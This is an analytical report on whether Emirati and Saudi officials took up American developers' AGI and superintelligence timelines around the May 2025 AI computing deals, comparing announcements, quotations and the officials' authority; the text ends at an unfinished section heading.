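# How Emirati and Saudi officials spoke of AGI and superintelligence in their AI computing deals with American firms

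## What was agreed in May 2025, and who speaks for each state on AI?

In May 2025 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced artificial intelligence (AI) computing projects with American companies that were among the largest planned anywhere. Most of the announcements came during President Donald Trump's Gulf tour of 13 to 16 May or within a few days of it. Firms that the two states own or back would build the data centres, and American firms would supply the chips and, in Abu Dhabi, run the machines. Some of the American firms were also saying publicly that AI would match or overtake people within a few years. Gulf officials may have committed money because they believed this, because they wanted non-oil income, or for some other reason. The main evidence is what they said at the time and since, so it matters what they had agreed to and which of them could speak for a state.

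Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though speakers set the threshold differently. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. A timeline is a forecast of when either will arrive. The best-known timelines come from developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI is the only developer among the American companies that joined Stargate UAE, the Abu Dhabi computing cluster. The others sell chips, networks or cloud services, and they profit from a building boom whether or not AGI arrives when forecast.

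Compute is shorthand for the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. The industry usually gives the size of a big site as its electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Sellers use "sovereign compute" for machines that a state owns, hosts on its soil, or simply has assured access to. In OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), it means that the company's models run on computers inside Britain, particularly for uses "where jurisdiction matters". Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, called Stargate UAE "sovereign infrastructure" although his own company and OpenAI were to operate it. The Saudi projects come closer to ownership, since a state company would build and hold the data centres, but their chips are also American and need the US government's permission to be exported.

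Both governments took up AI before 2025. In 2017 the UAE adopted a national AI strategy, which it later extended to 2031, and appointed the world's first federal minister for AI, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The strategy mostly concerns using AI in schools, hospitals, transport and energy. Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030, which Mohammed bin Salman launched in 2016, is a plan to wean the economy off oil, and Riyadh added AI to it later. Both plans predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. A belief that AGI was close is therefore a poor explanation for why either state took up AI, though it might explain why the projects had become so large by 2025.

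### The announcements in order

The Saudi side moved first. On 12 May, the day before Trump landed, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain, a company owned by the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. According to PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), Humain would run data centres and cloud services, offer AI models (including a large Arabic one), buy hardware, and bring together the kingdom's data-centre schemes. PIF said its AI strategy aimed to develop and diversify the Saudi economy. FTI Consulting distributed the release for the fund with a covering note that linked it to the president's visit that week.

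Humain announced its first two chip deals in Riyadh on 13 May. The first, with Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was for data centres of "up to" 500 MW over five years, holding several hundred thousand chips. NVIDIA (2025) gave specifics only for the first phase, a supercomputer with 18,000 of its GB300 chips. The second was with AMD, Nvidia's smaller competitor. The two companies would invest up to $10 billion in 500 MW over the same five years, with Humain providing the buildings, power and fibre links and AMD the chips and software. In its small print for investors, however, AMD (2025) gave the capacity as "up to 500 megawatts" and listed export rules and licensing among the risks to the plan.

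The AMD deal took months to settle into a legal form. In May, the trade newsletter Middle East AI News, in *Saudi forms AI-focused $10B joint venture with AMD*, already described a joint venture, with the network company Cisco also involved and 50 MW running by the end of 2025. But AMD (2025), Cisco and Humain did not announce until November that they would invest in a joint venture. It was to start operating in 2026 with a first phase of 100 MW and reach up to 1 GW by 2030, a later start than described in May and double the target.

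Two smaller Humain deals came out of the same visit. *The multi-trillion dollar deals agreed on Trump's trip* (Pasquali, 2025) lists a joint investment of more than $5 billion with Amazon Web Services in an "AI Zone" and a memorandum of understanding with the chip company Qualcomm. DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre company, planned to invest $20 billion in AI data centres and energy infrastructure in the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment*. In Qatar, the next stop, the closest equivalent was a $1 billion plan for quantum computing.

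Trump reached Abu Dhabi on 15 May, where he and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled a 5 GW "UAE–US AI Campus" covering ten square miles, with a 1 GW data centre as its first phase. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, would build the campus, and American companies would help to operate it. The two governments reserved its computing for American hyperscalers (the very large cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers. The campus is therefore sovereign compute in the sense that the UAE hosts it, but only partly in other senses.

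Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, calculated that 5 GW would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, more than any other AI project announced by then (The National, 2025). *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) puts the full campus's electricity demand at a quarter of the UAE's current total.

The campus was based on a framework between the two governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. In return for access to American technology, the UAE promised to tighten its security rules and to invest in, build or finance US data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as its own. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* (2025) notes that neither the White House nor the State Department said which chips the site would use, although the press reported up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The governments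 promised to set up a working group within 30 days. The group held its first interagency meeting on 26 March 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*.

Stargate UAE followed on 22 May, after Trump had gone home. Stargate is OpenAI's programme for building very large data centres, which it had launched in the United States that January. The Abu Dhabi version is a 1 GW cluster inside the campus, and mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), the text on the president's website, divides the work like this:

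- G42 builds the cluster.
- OpenAI and Oracle operate it.
- Nvidia supplies its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems.
- Cisco provides networking and security.
- SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, is a partner without a stated task.

The partners expected the first 200 MW to go live in 2026. Under the deal, the UAE would also invest in OpenAI's Stargate sites in the United States, but OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* does not give the amount. OpenAI and G42 did not disclose the cost of the Abu Dhabi cluster either. Similar American projects cost well over $10 billion, according to *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*, a blog post from IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society.

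The 5 GW Emirati campus includes the 1 GW Stargate UAE cluster, whose first stage is 200 MW. These figures are easy to confuse, and even the UAE's ambassador in Washington did so. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) presented the 5 GW campus as the joint project of the six companies that had signed up for the 1 GW cluster. The 5 GW figure is the least settled of the three, since the UAE was revising the campus plan after the Iran war, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

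### Contracts, pledges and headline totals

The White House valued the tour's deals at more than $2 trillion: $600 billion from Saudi Arabia, $1.2 trillion from Qatar and $200 billion from the UAE. Magid, Saini and Mills, reporting for Reuters as the tour ended, added up the specific deals and found a little over $700 billion. Up to $549 billion of that came from agreements between companies, many of them memorandums of understanding, which record an intention but do not oblige anyone to pay. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, announced 34 agreements worth up to $90 billion, but most were non-binding and had no stated value, and one, a long-term purchase of liquefied gas, was months old.

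A similar gap appeared in Trump's first term, when he said that Saudi Arabia had agreed to $450 billion of deals but actual trade and investment between 2017 and 2020 came to less than $300 billion. In 2025 the oil price was also falling, and an economist quoted in the BBC's *Did Trump really strike Gulf deals worth $2tn?* thought it would be "very hard" for Saudi Arabia to find $600 billion.

The largest sum itemised in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* is $181 billion. This is a forecast of what a cloud programme involving Amazon would add to the UAE's digital economy by 2033, not a spending commitment. The UAE's promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years dates from March 2025 and covers energy and manufacturing as well as AI. The White House gave no price for the AI campus.

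None of the AI deal announcements fixed all three of quantity, price and delivery date. Nvidia and Humain gave a number of chips for the first phase, but no price. AMD and Humain gave a maximum price and a maximum size. The Stargate UAE announcement gave a size and a year. Some of these deals may well have firmer contracts behind them, since companies rarely publish their purchase orders. The UAE's most definite gain was a signed agreement with Washington that put it on a path to the chips it wanted.

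An official who launches a non-binding project beside a visiting president has good reason to sound ambitious and little reason to explain what he really expects AI to do by 2030. His remarks to a home audience, or to people whose money is at stake, are better evidence of what he believes than his speech at the launch.

### Who speaks for the UAE

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. Its president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, also rules Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate. Abu Dhabi's own institutions hold much of the power over AI, more than the federal cabinet does.

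The central figure is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother. He is deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairs its Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. In a 2024 profile, TIME called him the steward of a $1.5 trillion empire that included two sovereign wealth funds and G42, and named him as chairman of MGX, a state investor that specialises in AI. He therefore oversees the policy, the company that builds the campus and a fund that buys into American AI firms. The Commerce Department's announcement of the campus quoted only Tahnoon and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Apart from the president's, Tahnoon's statements about where AI is heading are about as close to Emirati policy as any official's can be.

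Tahnoon's council has steered AI regulation and policy in Abu Dhabi and leads funding, investment and research programmes, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues resolution*, which lists the members the ruler named in October 2025. Its secretary general, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, runs Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds. Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council* reports that he is also vice-chair of MGX and chairs the board of the emirate's AI university. Although he is not a minister, the UAE chose him as Lutnick's counterpart for the wider economic framework of 16 May 2025, and he was still reporting on it in Washington a year later, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026). When Al Mubarak explains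 why Mubadala or MGX buys AI assets, he speaks both as an investor and as one of the people who set the policy.

The two ministers whose remarks on AI come up most often belong to the federal government. Omar Al Olama has held the AI portfolio since the UAE created it in 2017, and Mohammad Al Gergawi was minister of cabinet affairs at the time of the deals. They can speak for the federal government with full authority, but neither is on the October 2025 list of members of Tahnoon's council, and Abu Dhabi controls the main companies behind the campus (G42, MGX and Mubadala). The ministers' forecasts are therefore good evidence of how the cabinet thinks about AI, but weaker evidence of why Abu Dhabi committed to 5 GW.

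It is harder to say whether Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42, speaks for the state. His company is state-backed, and the Commerce Department called it the UAE's "national AI champion". He also sits on the council, by resolution of the ruler, so he helps make the policy that his own company carries out. But the official list shows a difference in rank, with the council's other appointed members titled "His Excellency" and Peng Xiao "Mr". He has no ministry, answers to no cabinet and cannot commit the state's budget or sign for it abroad. He also sells computing, so a forecast of enormous demand for AI suits his business whether or not he believes it. His public statements show what his patrons are content to have said in their name, but they are evidence of state policy only when Tahnoon or a minister says the same.

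### Who speaks for Saudi Arabia

The Saudi chain of command is shorter. Mohammed bin Salman is crown prince and prime minister, and he chairs both Humain and PIF, which created it. There is no council between him and the company. If he gave a date for AGI as the reason for building data centres, the only higher authority on AI to check it against would be his father, King Salman.

Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, is in much the same position as Peng Xiao. In the Nvidia announcement of May 2025 he spoke of "realizing the Kingdom's ambitions", as an official might. In the AMD announcement of the same day he spoke as a salesman, with an "open invitation to the world's innovators". He has since gained more reason to promote Humain. *From launch to IPO* (Arab News, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the company was preparing for a possible stock-market listing, which gives him future shareholders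 to impress. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reports that Aramco now holds 49% and PIF 51%, so the head of the oil company now also speaks about Humain as an owner.

Abdullah Alswaha is Saudi Arabia's minister of communications and information technology. In the Nvidia announcement, he thanked the company for its partnership with the kingdom, while Amin spoke as Humain's chief. Khalid Al-Falih was investment minister, responsible for bringing in foreign capital, so he was usually speaking to people he hoped would invest. He held that post from February 2020 until 12 February 2026, when a royal decree made him a minister of state, according to *Saudi Arabia replaces investment minister in cabinet reshuffle* (Mostafa, 2026). He was therefore investment minister during the deals, and his remarks after leaving the post carry less weight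 on investment policy. His successor, Fahad Al-Saif, came from PIF, where his responsibilities had included the fund's AI strategy, according to the Saudi Ministry of Investment's *His Excellency Mr Fahad bin Abduljalil Al-Saif*.

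## How soon did the American partners expect AGI, and did the May 2025 announcements repeat it?

In the first half of 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each expected AI to match or overtake people by about 2030, and one thought it might do so in 2025.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the loosest date. "I think AGI will probably get developed during this president's term," he told Bloomberg Businessweek in an interview published in early January 2025, referring to Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. The same week he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI" and was starting to aim at superintelligence. Two weeks later, amid rumours of a breakthrough, he posted that the company had not built AGI and would not release it the next month. On 10 June he wrote in an essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that "the takeoff has started". He expected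 systems capable of original insights in 2026 and perhaps useful robots in 2027. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. By that definition, a government that believed Altman in January 2025 should have been planning for machines that could do most paid work within four years.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dislikes the term AGI and writes "powerful AI" instead. On 11 February, after a summit of governments in Paris, he compared it to a country of geniuses in a data centre. He thought it could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". In March Anthropic gave the White House a narrower forecast of late 2026 or early 2027. The company had no part in the May deals, but Abu Dhabi already had a stake in it, because a subsidiary of Mubadala had bought about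 $500 million of Anthropic's shares in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The purchase is weak evidence that the buyer believed the forecast, because the shares were sold in a bankruptcy.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, gave the earliest dates and has had to move them. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI smarter than the smartest human was "probably next year, within two years". On 16 June 2025, at an event for young founders in San Francisco, he said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". MGX had joined xAI's funding round in December 2024.

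Masayoshi Son, the chief executive of SoftBank, one of the Stargate UAE partners, told an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024 that superintelligence ten thousand times as clever as a human brain would exist by 2035. All four men were raising or spending very large sums on AI, and a near date for AGI gives investors a good reason to hurry. The forecasts may still have been sincere, but Gulf officials had heard them as part of a sales pitch, and could have repeated or ignored them for reasons that had little to do with whether they were true.

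Nvidia, which sells chips, had less need to predict when AGI would arrive. Jensen Huang, its founder and chief executive, argues mainly from demand. He says that more people use AI every year and each answer takes more computing than it used to, so the world needs more data centres. At Nvidia's conference in March 2025 he said that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, had raised the need for computing about a hundredfold over what the industry had expected a year earlier. He has a view on AGI but doesn't base his case for buying chips on it. At Stanford in 2024 he guessed that AI would pass any human test within five years, but added that AGI could be much further away by other definitions.

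### What Musk and Huang told the Riyadh forum

Middle East AI News' *LIVE Tech Blog* (2025) listed Musk and Huang among the technology leaders expected to speak at the Saudi-US Investment Forum on 13 May. It did not list Altman or Amodei.

Musk shared the stage with Abdullah Alswaha, the Saudi communications minister. According to the ministry's account, *Elon Musk in Riyadh* (MCIT, 2025), he predicted that humanoid robots could make the world economy ten times larger and bring an economy of abundance with a high income for everyone. That would seem to require something like AGI, but the account doesn't use the term or give a year. *Musk sees Saudi future with robots and self-driving taxis* (Circuit) quotes him as saying, "I think we're headed to a radically different world." He gave no date even for bringing Tesla's driverless taxis to the kingdom, according to *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxis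 are coming to streets of Saudi Arabia* (Cabral, 2025), although the head of Uber had just promised autonomous cars there in 2025.

All three accounts are summaries, and the ministry's looks like a translation. In it, Musk recommends "comprehensive high income", which is presumably his usual phrase "universal high income" translated into Arabic and back. A passing mention of AGI could have been lost in summary or translation, but it is less likely that all three accounts would have left out a firm forecast by the world's richest man that superintelligence would arrive by 2026.

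Alswaha opened the session by saying that relations between the two countries had moved from an economy based on energy to one based on innovation, technology and AI. Huang described a new use for energy at the same forum. "Saudi Arabia is rich in energy," he said, and the kingdom was turning that energy into AI supercomputers, "essentially factories of intelligence", according to Bridge MENA's *Nvidia to Sell Over 18,000 AI Chips to Saudi Arabia’s Humain*. Neither the minister's argument nor Huang's depends on when AGI arrives.

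Huang used the factory line again six days later, telling an audience in Taipei that AI was infrastructure which, like electricity, "needs factories", according to *NVIDIA CEO Envisions AI Infrastructure Industry Worth ‘Trillions of Dollars’* (Caulfield, 2025) on Nvidia's blog. Keith Strier, a senior vice president at Nvidia's competitor AMD, made much the same case, telling Middle East AI News that nations would seek deeper partnerships to meet "the compute demands of digital economies". The American executives who sold most of the hardware that week thus gave their hosts a reason to spend that would hold even if Altman, Amodei and Musk were all wrong about how soon AGI would arrive.

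### A test of adoption

It is easy to find a Gulf official praising AI beside an American chief executive and conclude that he shares the American's forecast. Four questions make the comparison stricter. Does the official use the term AGI or superintelligence, or plainly describe the same thing? Does he accept a date for it? Does he credit a developer with that date? Does he give the date as a reason to spend? An imaginary minister shows how a statement can pass or fail:

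- "AI will transform every sector of our economy." He fails on all four, since this could be true if AGI never came.
- "Our country will be ready for AGI." He uses the term but gives no date.
- "AGI will be here by 2029." He accepts a date, though it may be his own guess.
- "OpenAI expects AGI by 2029, and I think it is right." He credits a developer, but he has not connected the forecast to any money.
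- "OpenAI expects AGI by 2029, and I think it is right, so our data centre must be running by 2028." He passes on all four, and this is full adoption.

A minister counts as repeating the forecast only if he endorses it himself. It would not be enough for him to say that Altman mentioned 2029 over dinner. A description of AGI counts even without the term, since otherwise Amodei's own forecast would be excluded because he prefers the term "powerful AI".

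A statement can meet a later item on the list without meeting the earlier ones. A minister might arrive at his own date for AGI, never mention OpenAI, and build a data centre because he expects AGI by then. He would not have adopted a developer's timeline, but his belief that AGI is near would still explain his spending, so the question about spending matters most. The test also covers only public statements. An official who privately expects AGI in 2028 may see no advantage in saying so, particularly if he is also asking Washington for the chips.

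### The announcements side by side

OpenAI had the strongest reason to mention AGI, and it did so in its announcement of Stargate UAE, which described Stargate as computing capacity "in service of safe, secure, and broadly beneficial AGI". The table compares that announcement with nine other texts from the same month. The third column records whether each text uses "AGI" or "superintelligence", and the fourth lists every future date the text gives for an AI project.

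| Text | Author | AGI or superintelligence? | Future dates | Benefits promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of "OpenAI for Countries", 7 May | OpenAI | Neither, only "our mission" | None | Growth, health care, education, start-ups |
| Launch of Humain, 12 May | PIF, in the copy sent out by OMalia | Neither | None | Diversification, a global AI hub, local inventions |
| Fact sheet on Saudi Arabia, 13 May | White House | Neither | None | Saudi money for American industry, jobs |
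| Saudi partnerships with Nvidia, 13 May | NVIDIA | Neither | Up to 500 MW over five years | National AI infrastructure, training, diversification |
| Unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus, 15 May | US Department of Commerce and UAE Embassy, in two versions | Neither | None | Computing for the region, a research hub |
| Fact sheet on the UAE, 15 May | White House | Neither | Gains from a cloud programme by 2033 | American jobs and exports, "dominance in AI" |
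| Security paper for "OpenAI for Countries", 17 May | OpenAI | AGI | None | American leadership, a coalition of allies |
| Joint release on Stargate UAE, 22 May | Six companies, reposted by mohamedbinzayed.ae | Neither | First 200 MW in 2026 | Scientific discovery, growth, national development |
| OpenAI's own page on Stargate UAE, 22 May | OpenAI | AGI | First 200 MW in 2026 | Better public services, ChatGPT nationwide |
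| Ambassador's statement, 28 May | Al Otaiba | Neither | 200 MW in 2026 | "Broadly beneficial AI", safeguards for American technology |

Of the ten texts, only two contain the term AGI, both written by OpenAI, and none contains the term superintelligence. Every date in the texts is for megawatts or money. OpenAI gave no year for AGI, so an Emirati official who endorsed its Stargate UAE page word for word would have passed only the first of the four questions.

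On that page, OpenAI also applied the term only to Stargate as a whole, across the world. For the UAE, it wrote of using its tools in government, energy, health care, education and transport, and of the country becoming the first to enable ChatGPT nationwide, all of which are uses for the AI of 2025. The AGI phrase is closer to a company motto than to a forecast, since OpenAI repeats it in other policy documents. Its *Public policy agenda*, a later text with no connection to the Gulf, again gives the company's mission as "ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity".

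### How OpenAI sold the idea to governments

Stargate UAE was the first project of a programme that OpenAI had launched two weeks earlier. In the launch post, OpenAI (2025) offered governments help in building data centres at home, a version of ChatGPT in their own language, and a jointly financed start-up fund. In return, the governments would invest in Stargate's expansion. OpenAI wanted ten such partnerships in a first phase. It had both commercial and political motives. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) pointed out that foreign expansion would help the company's huge investments pay off, and OpenAI argued that the programme would help Washington against China.

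OpenAI told the interested governments that AI infrastructure would be the backbone of "future economic growth and national development". Two weeks later, in the joint release on Stargate UAE, the six companies promised in the same words that the cluster would fuel both. Perhaps OpenAI's staff had picked up the phrase from governments they were talking to, as the company wrote that many had asked it for help. But OpenAI was already making the economic argument before the UAE deal was public, so the phrase can't show that the UAE brought that argument while OpenAI brought one about AGI.

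OpenAI mentioned AGI in the first sentence of the security paper it added to the launch post on 17 May. The company wrote the paper largely with Washington in mind, and listed three principles for the programme: to keep its lead in technology, to build an international coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", and to keep the most advanced AI infrastructure in America. It also warned that some advanced models might carry risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments", and promised to assess each model before deploying it.

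That warning affects what a host country could expect to get. If a Gulf government had accepted Altman's date and wanted a data centre so that it would have AGI on its own soil, OpenAI could still have decided, under its policy, that its most capable model was too risky to run there. Larry Ellison of Oracle offered more in the joint release, saying the platform would connect UAE agencies and businesses to "the world's most advanced AI models", but he did not guarantee that every future model would be available in Abu Dhabi. A government spending mainly to secure AGI would have wanted such a guarantee. None of the ten texts contains one, though a private contract might.

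Like "AGI", the word "democratic" is missing from the joint release on Stargate UAE, although OpenAI's own page about the project kept the phrase "rooted in democratic values". At the programme's launch, OpenAI had promised an alternative to "authoritarian versions of AI" and listed preventing governments from using AI "to amass control" among its democratic principles. Justin Hendrix, in *OpenAI is wrapping itself in the American flag to sell democratic AI* (2025), treated this as branding and questioned whether a close partnership with the US government was the best way to advance democratic AI. Ten days after his article, the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies, became the programme's first partner.

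### The Saudi and American texts

PIF did not mention AGI when it launched Humain. The fund gave several reasons for AI companies to come to Saudi Arabia in *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse*, in the copy its American public relations firm sent to a contact (OMalia, 2025). It said that the country can process large volumes of data because it lies where three continents meet, that its economy is growing, and that its people are young and good with technology. It also said that the country had come first for government strategy in a 2024 ranking of national AI efforts. A development agency would make the same points about any promising industry. Promoting a young, skilled population also seems inconsistent with expecting machines to do most intellectual work soon, though PIF may simply have reused its standard pitch.

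Saudi officials spoke similarly in the announcement with Nvidia (NVIDIA, 2025). Abdullah Alghamdi, the president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, hoped for a "knowledge-based society" and an advanced digital economy in line with Vision 2030. His authority was to install up to 5,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, separately from Humain's much larger order. Nvidia wrote that the partnerships fitted the kingdom's goal of economic diversification. The "Age of Reasoning" in the headline is better read as a reference to the reasoning models that Huang credits with the surge in demand than as a forecast.

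The White House fact sheets on the UAE and Saudi Arabia do not mention AGI either. The UAE sheet presents the AI agreement as a way to secure American "dominance in AI" and lists it with aircraft orders, an aluminium smelter in Oklahoma and a plan for small nuclear reactors. The Saudi sheet mentions AI only once, in the item on DataVolt's American data centres. It leaves out Humain, though it includes a plant making intravenous fluids and a leopard exhibit at the National Zoo. The White House wrote both sheets to show American voters what the president had won for them, so the omission of AGI does not show whether the administration, like Altman, expected it before the end of Trump's term.

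These findings hold for the English texts. The Arabic versions need a separate reading, because translators and news agencies do not always keep the same wording. In its English text, PIF promised "one of the world's most powerful multimodal Arabic large language models". Argaam's *Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI leader* (2025), which reported the Saudi Press Agency text in English, has the smaller claim of one of the best in Arabic. The Arabic for AGI is "الذكاء الاصطناعي العام", and a common term for superintelligence is "الذكاء الفائق". A search for the first produces false matches because "العام" can mean "general", "public" or "the year", so an ordinary phrase about "artificial intelligence last year" can contain the same three words.

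### What a joint release can show

The project's six companies wrote the joint release on Stargate UAE, according to Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub*. The Emirati government was not among them, but the presidency then put the text on its own website, with small changes from the copy SoftBank published. The presidency added Sheikh Mohamed's attendance to the first sentence and a paragraph naming the other royal guests, and it cut a clause recalling that Trump had been present when the campus was announced. It kept all the executives' quotations, with British spelling.

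Companies usually draft such an announcement together, and each can object to a word, but each also signs sentences that others wrote. If the six had written that AGI would arrive by 2029, and the presidency had reposted it, that would have been fairly strong evidence that the UAE was content to be associated with the forecast. The fact that the announcement doesn't mention AGI is much weaker evidence of the UAE's view, because any of the six could have removed the term, or nobody may have suggested it.

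The executives' quotations are a little more revealing, since each speaker at least approved his own. Altman promised "safer medicines, personalized learning, and modernized energy" but did not mention AGI, although his company put it near the top of its own page that day. Son, who had promised Riyadh superintelligence by 2035, wrote of "the next information revolution". Peng Xiao of G42 praised "responsible innovation and meaningful global progress" and wanted to bring the benefits of AI to economies, societies and people. His quotation fails on all four questions, but so does that of Altman, who certainly believed AGI was near. A bland quotation in a launch release therefore doesn't show that the speaker is a sceptic. Most likely, everyone adjusted their words to the occasion.

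The US and Emirati governments published different versions of the 15 May campus announcement, and even the quotations differ, so they are not a safe guide to what an official said. In the US Department of Commerce's version, Sheikh Tahnoon calls "today's agreement" a testament to the two countries' collaboration. In the Emirati news agency's version, which the UAE Embassy in Washington posted as *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), he says the same of "today's unveiling of this campus". The American version also has Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, welcoming "strong security guarantees" against the diversion of American technology. The Emirati version lacks that sentence, as well as the one in which the UAE commits itself to stringent measures against diversion. It keeps the next sentence, on working with the US to regulate access to the computing, but without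 the reference to stronger checks on customers.

It is unclear which version came first, so we cannot tell who made the cuts. But the differences fit each side's interests. Washington wanted readers to know that the chips would be guarded, and Abu Dhabi preferred not to dwell on the suspicion that they might be diverted. The editors were evidently willing to alter a cabinet secretary's quotation over a point they cared about. Both versions leave out AGI and keep Tahnoon's hope for "transformative benefits for humanity" unchanged.

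The ambassador's statement of 28 May comes closest to showing an Emirati official choosing between "AGI" and "AI". Al Otaiba or his staff evidently worked from OpenAI's page, or something derived from it. Like OpenAI, he wrote that the project "expands global AI infrastructure and access, in coordination with the U.S. Government", and described "dual investments". But he wrote of "safe, secure and broadly beneficial AI" where OpenAI had written of "safe, secure, and broadly beneficial AGI".

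The one-letter difference could be a typing error, a copy editor's change, or deliberate. OpenAI had described a worldwide programme that served AGI in the long run, whereas the ambassador was describing what the project would deliver "in the UAE, U.S. and around the world". With AGI in that sentence, the UAE would have been promising to deliver it from Abu Dhabi, to Washington readers who were still arguing over whether to send the chips. He had good reason to avoid that promise, even if he agreed with everything Altman had said about when AGI would arrive.

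## How do Emirati officials describe where AI is heading, and when?

Emirati officials had many chances outside the launch announcements to say what they expected of AI, and they mostly talked about public services, productivity and the country's standing. The clearest forecast of AGI came from Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42, who said about a year and a half before the May 2025 deals that he thought it was within reach in a decade.

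When officials give dates for AI, they may be making a forecast, describing a long-range vision or setting an administrative target. A forecast of AGI is a claim about what machines will be able to do by some date. A long-range vision covers decades and names no particular ability, so hardly anything that happens could refute it. An administrative target is a promise about what a government will do, and ministers can often keep it with software already on sale. A cabinet could set a target of "AI in half of government by 2028" while expecting no further progress in AI, even though the target may sound as bold as "AGI by 2028".

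### Sheikh Tahnoon and the president's circle

Sheikh Tahnoon has great power over AI, but his public remarks about its future have all been short and general. On 28 January 2025 he wrote on X that he had met Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, and discussed "future trends in artificial intelligence". According to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed* (2025), his message was that investing in AI strengthens the UAE's position. Less than four months before the campus deal, he had thus given a reason to spend on AI. That reason concerns national standing and does not depend on whether or when AGI arrives.

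That September, G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university were about to release K2 Think, an open-source reasoning model. The announcement on the president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae (2025), called reasoning "the next great frontier of artificial intelligence" and promised new levels of scientific discovery. Tahnoon called the launch an important step, according to The National (2025). American developers were already selling reasoning models, so the UAE was catching up on this "frontier", and much of the boast was about K2 Think's small size and efficiency.

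Tahnoon was also present that month when the president received Sam Altman. The official account, *UAE President receives OpenAI CEO* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), linked the work with OpenAI to the UAE's development plans and its "drive to build a knowledge-based economy".

In October Tahnoon chaired a meeting of his AI council, which reviewed a plan to make Abu Dhabi the world's first "AI-enabled government" by 2027, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In the presence of Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, Tahnoon bin Zayed* (2025). The 2027 target is administrative. The emirate had set aside about 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) for government AI between 2025 and 2027.

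The best evidence that Tahnoon believes in very capable AI is Peng Xiao's account of how he designed part of his home, reported in *ChatGPT-designed part of Sheikh Tahnoon's home hailed as AI becomes 'new lifestyle'* (Nagraj, 2025). Peng said that Tahnoon used 500 ChatGPT prompts to design a Japanese-style compound by the sea himself, which allowed builders to finish it in less than a year. Peng added that few people work in Tahnoon's office, where AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) outnumber staff by ten to one.

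Peng works for Tahnoon and was praising Altman's product while sharing a platform with him, so the numbers may be inflated. Even so, someone who writes 500 prompts has formed his own view of the technology, and Peng seems to have concluded that the AI of 2025 could already do a great deal of work. Even a person with no opinion about AGI could want several gigawatts of computing for that reason alone.

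Tahnoon did not mention AGI, a date for it or a developer's forecast in his remarks from that year. In his strongest statement, the one about investment, he gave a reason to spend that was unrelated to any timeline. He may have said more in private, or in Arabic speeches that the English-language press did not cover.

Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, had an unusually good opportunity to talk about AGI on 28 November 2025, when he opened a session on AI strategy at a palace in Abu Dhabi before the president, the crown prince and much of the cabinet. Peng Xiao, Omar Al Olama and the chief executive of MGX also took part. According to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE President attends artificial intelligence session alongside ministers, officials* (2025), Al Mubarak described the leadership's vision for AI and gave examples of how AI affects daily life. Other speakers covered health care,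 schools and cybersecurity, and presented an index of how well language models reflect Emirati values. Someone used a phone to demonstrate how a government app renews a car's registration.

The account mentions "profound global transformations driven by AI" but not AGI. That agenda would be odd for rulers who expected machines to match people within four years. But the account is edited and paraphrases Al Mubarak, and a presidential office would probably not publish the more sensitive parts of such a briefing.

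### Peng Xiao, from AGI to the intelligence grid

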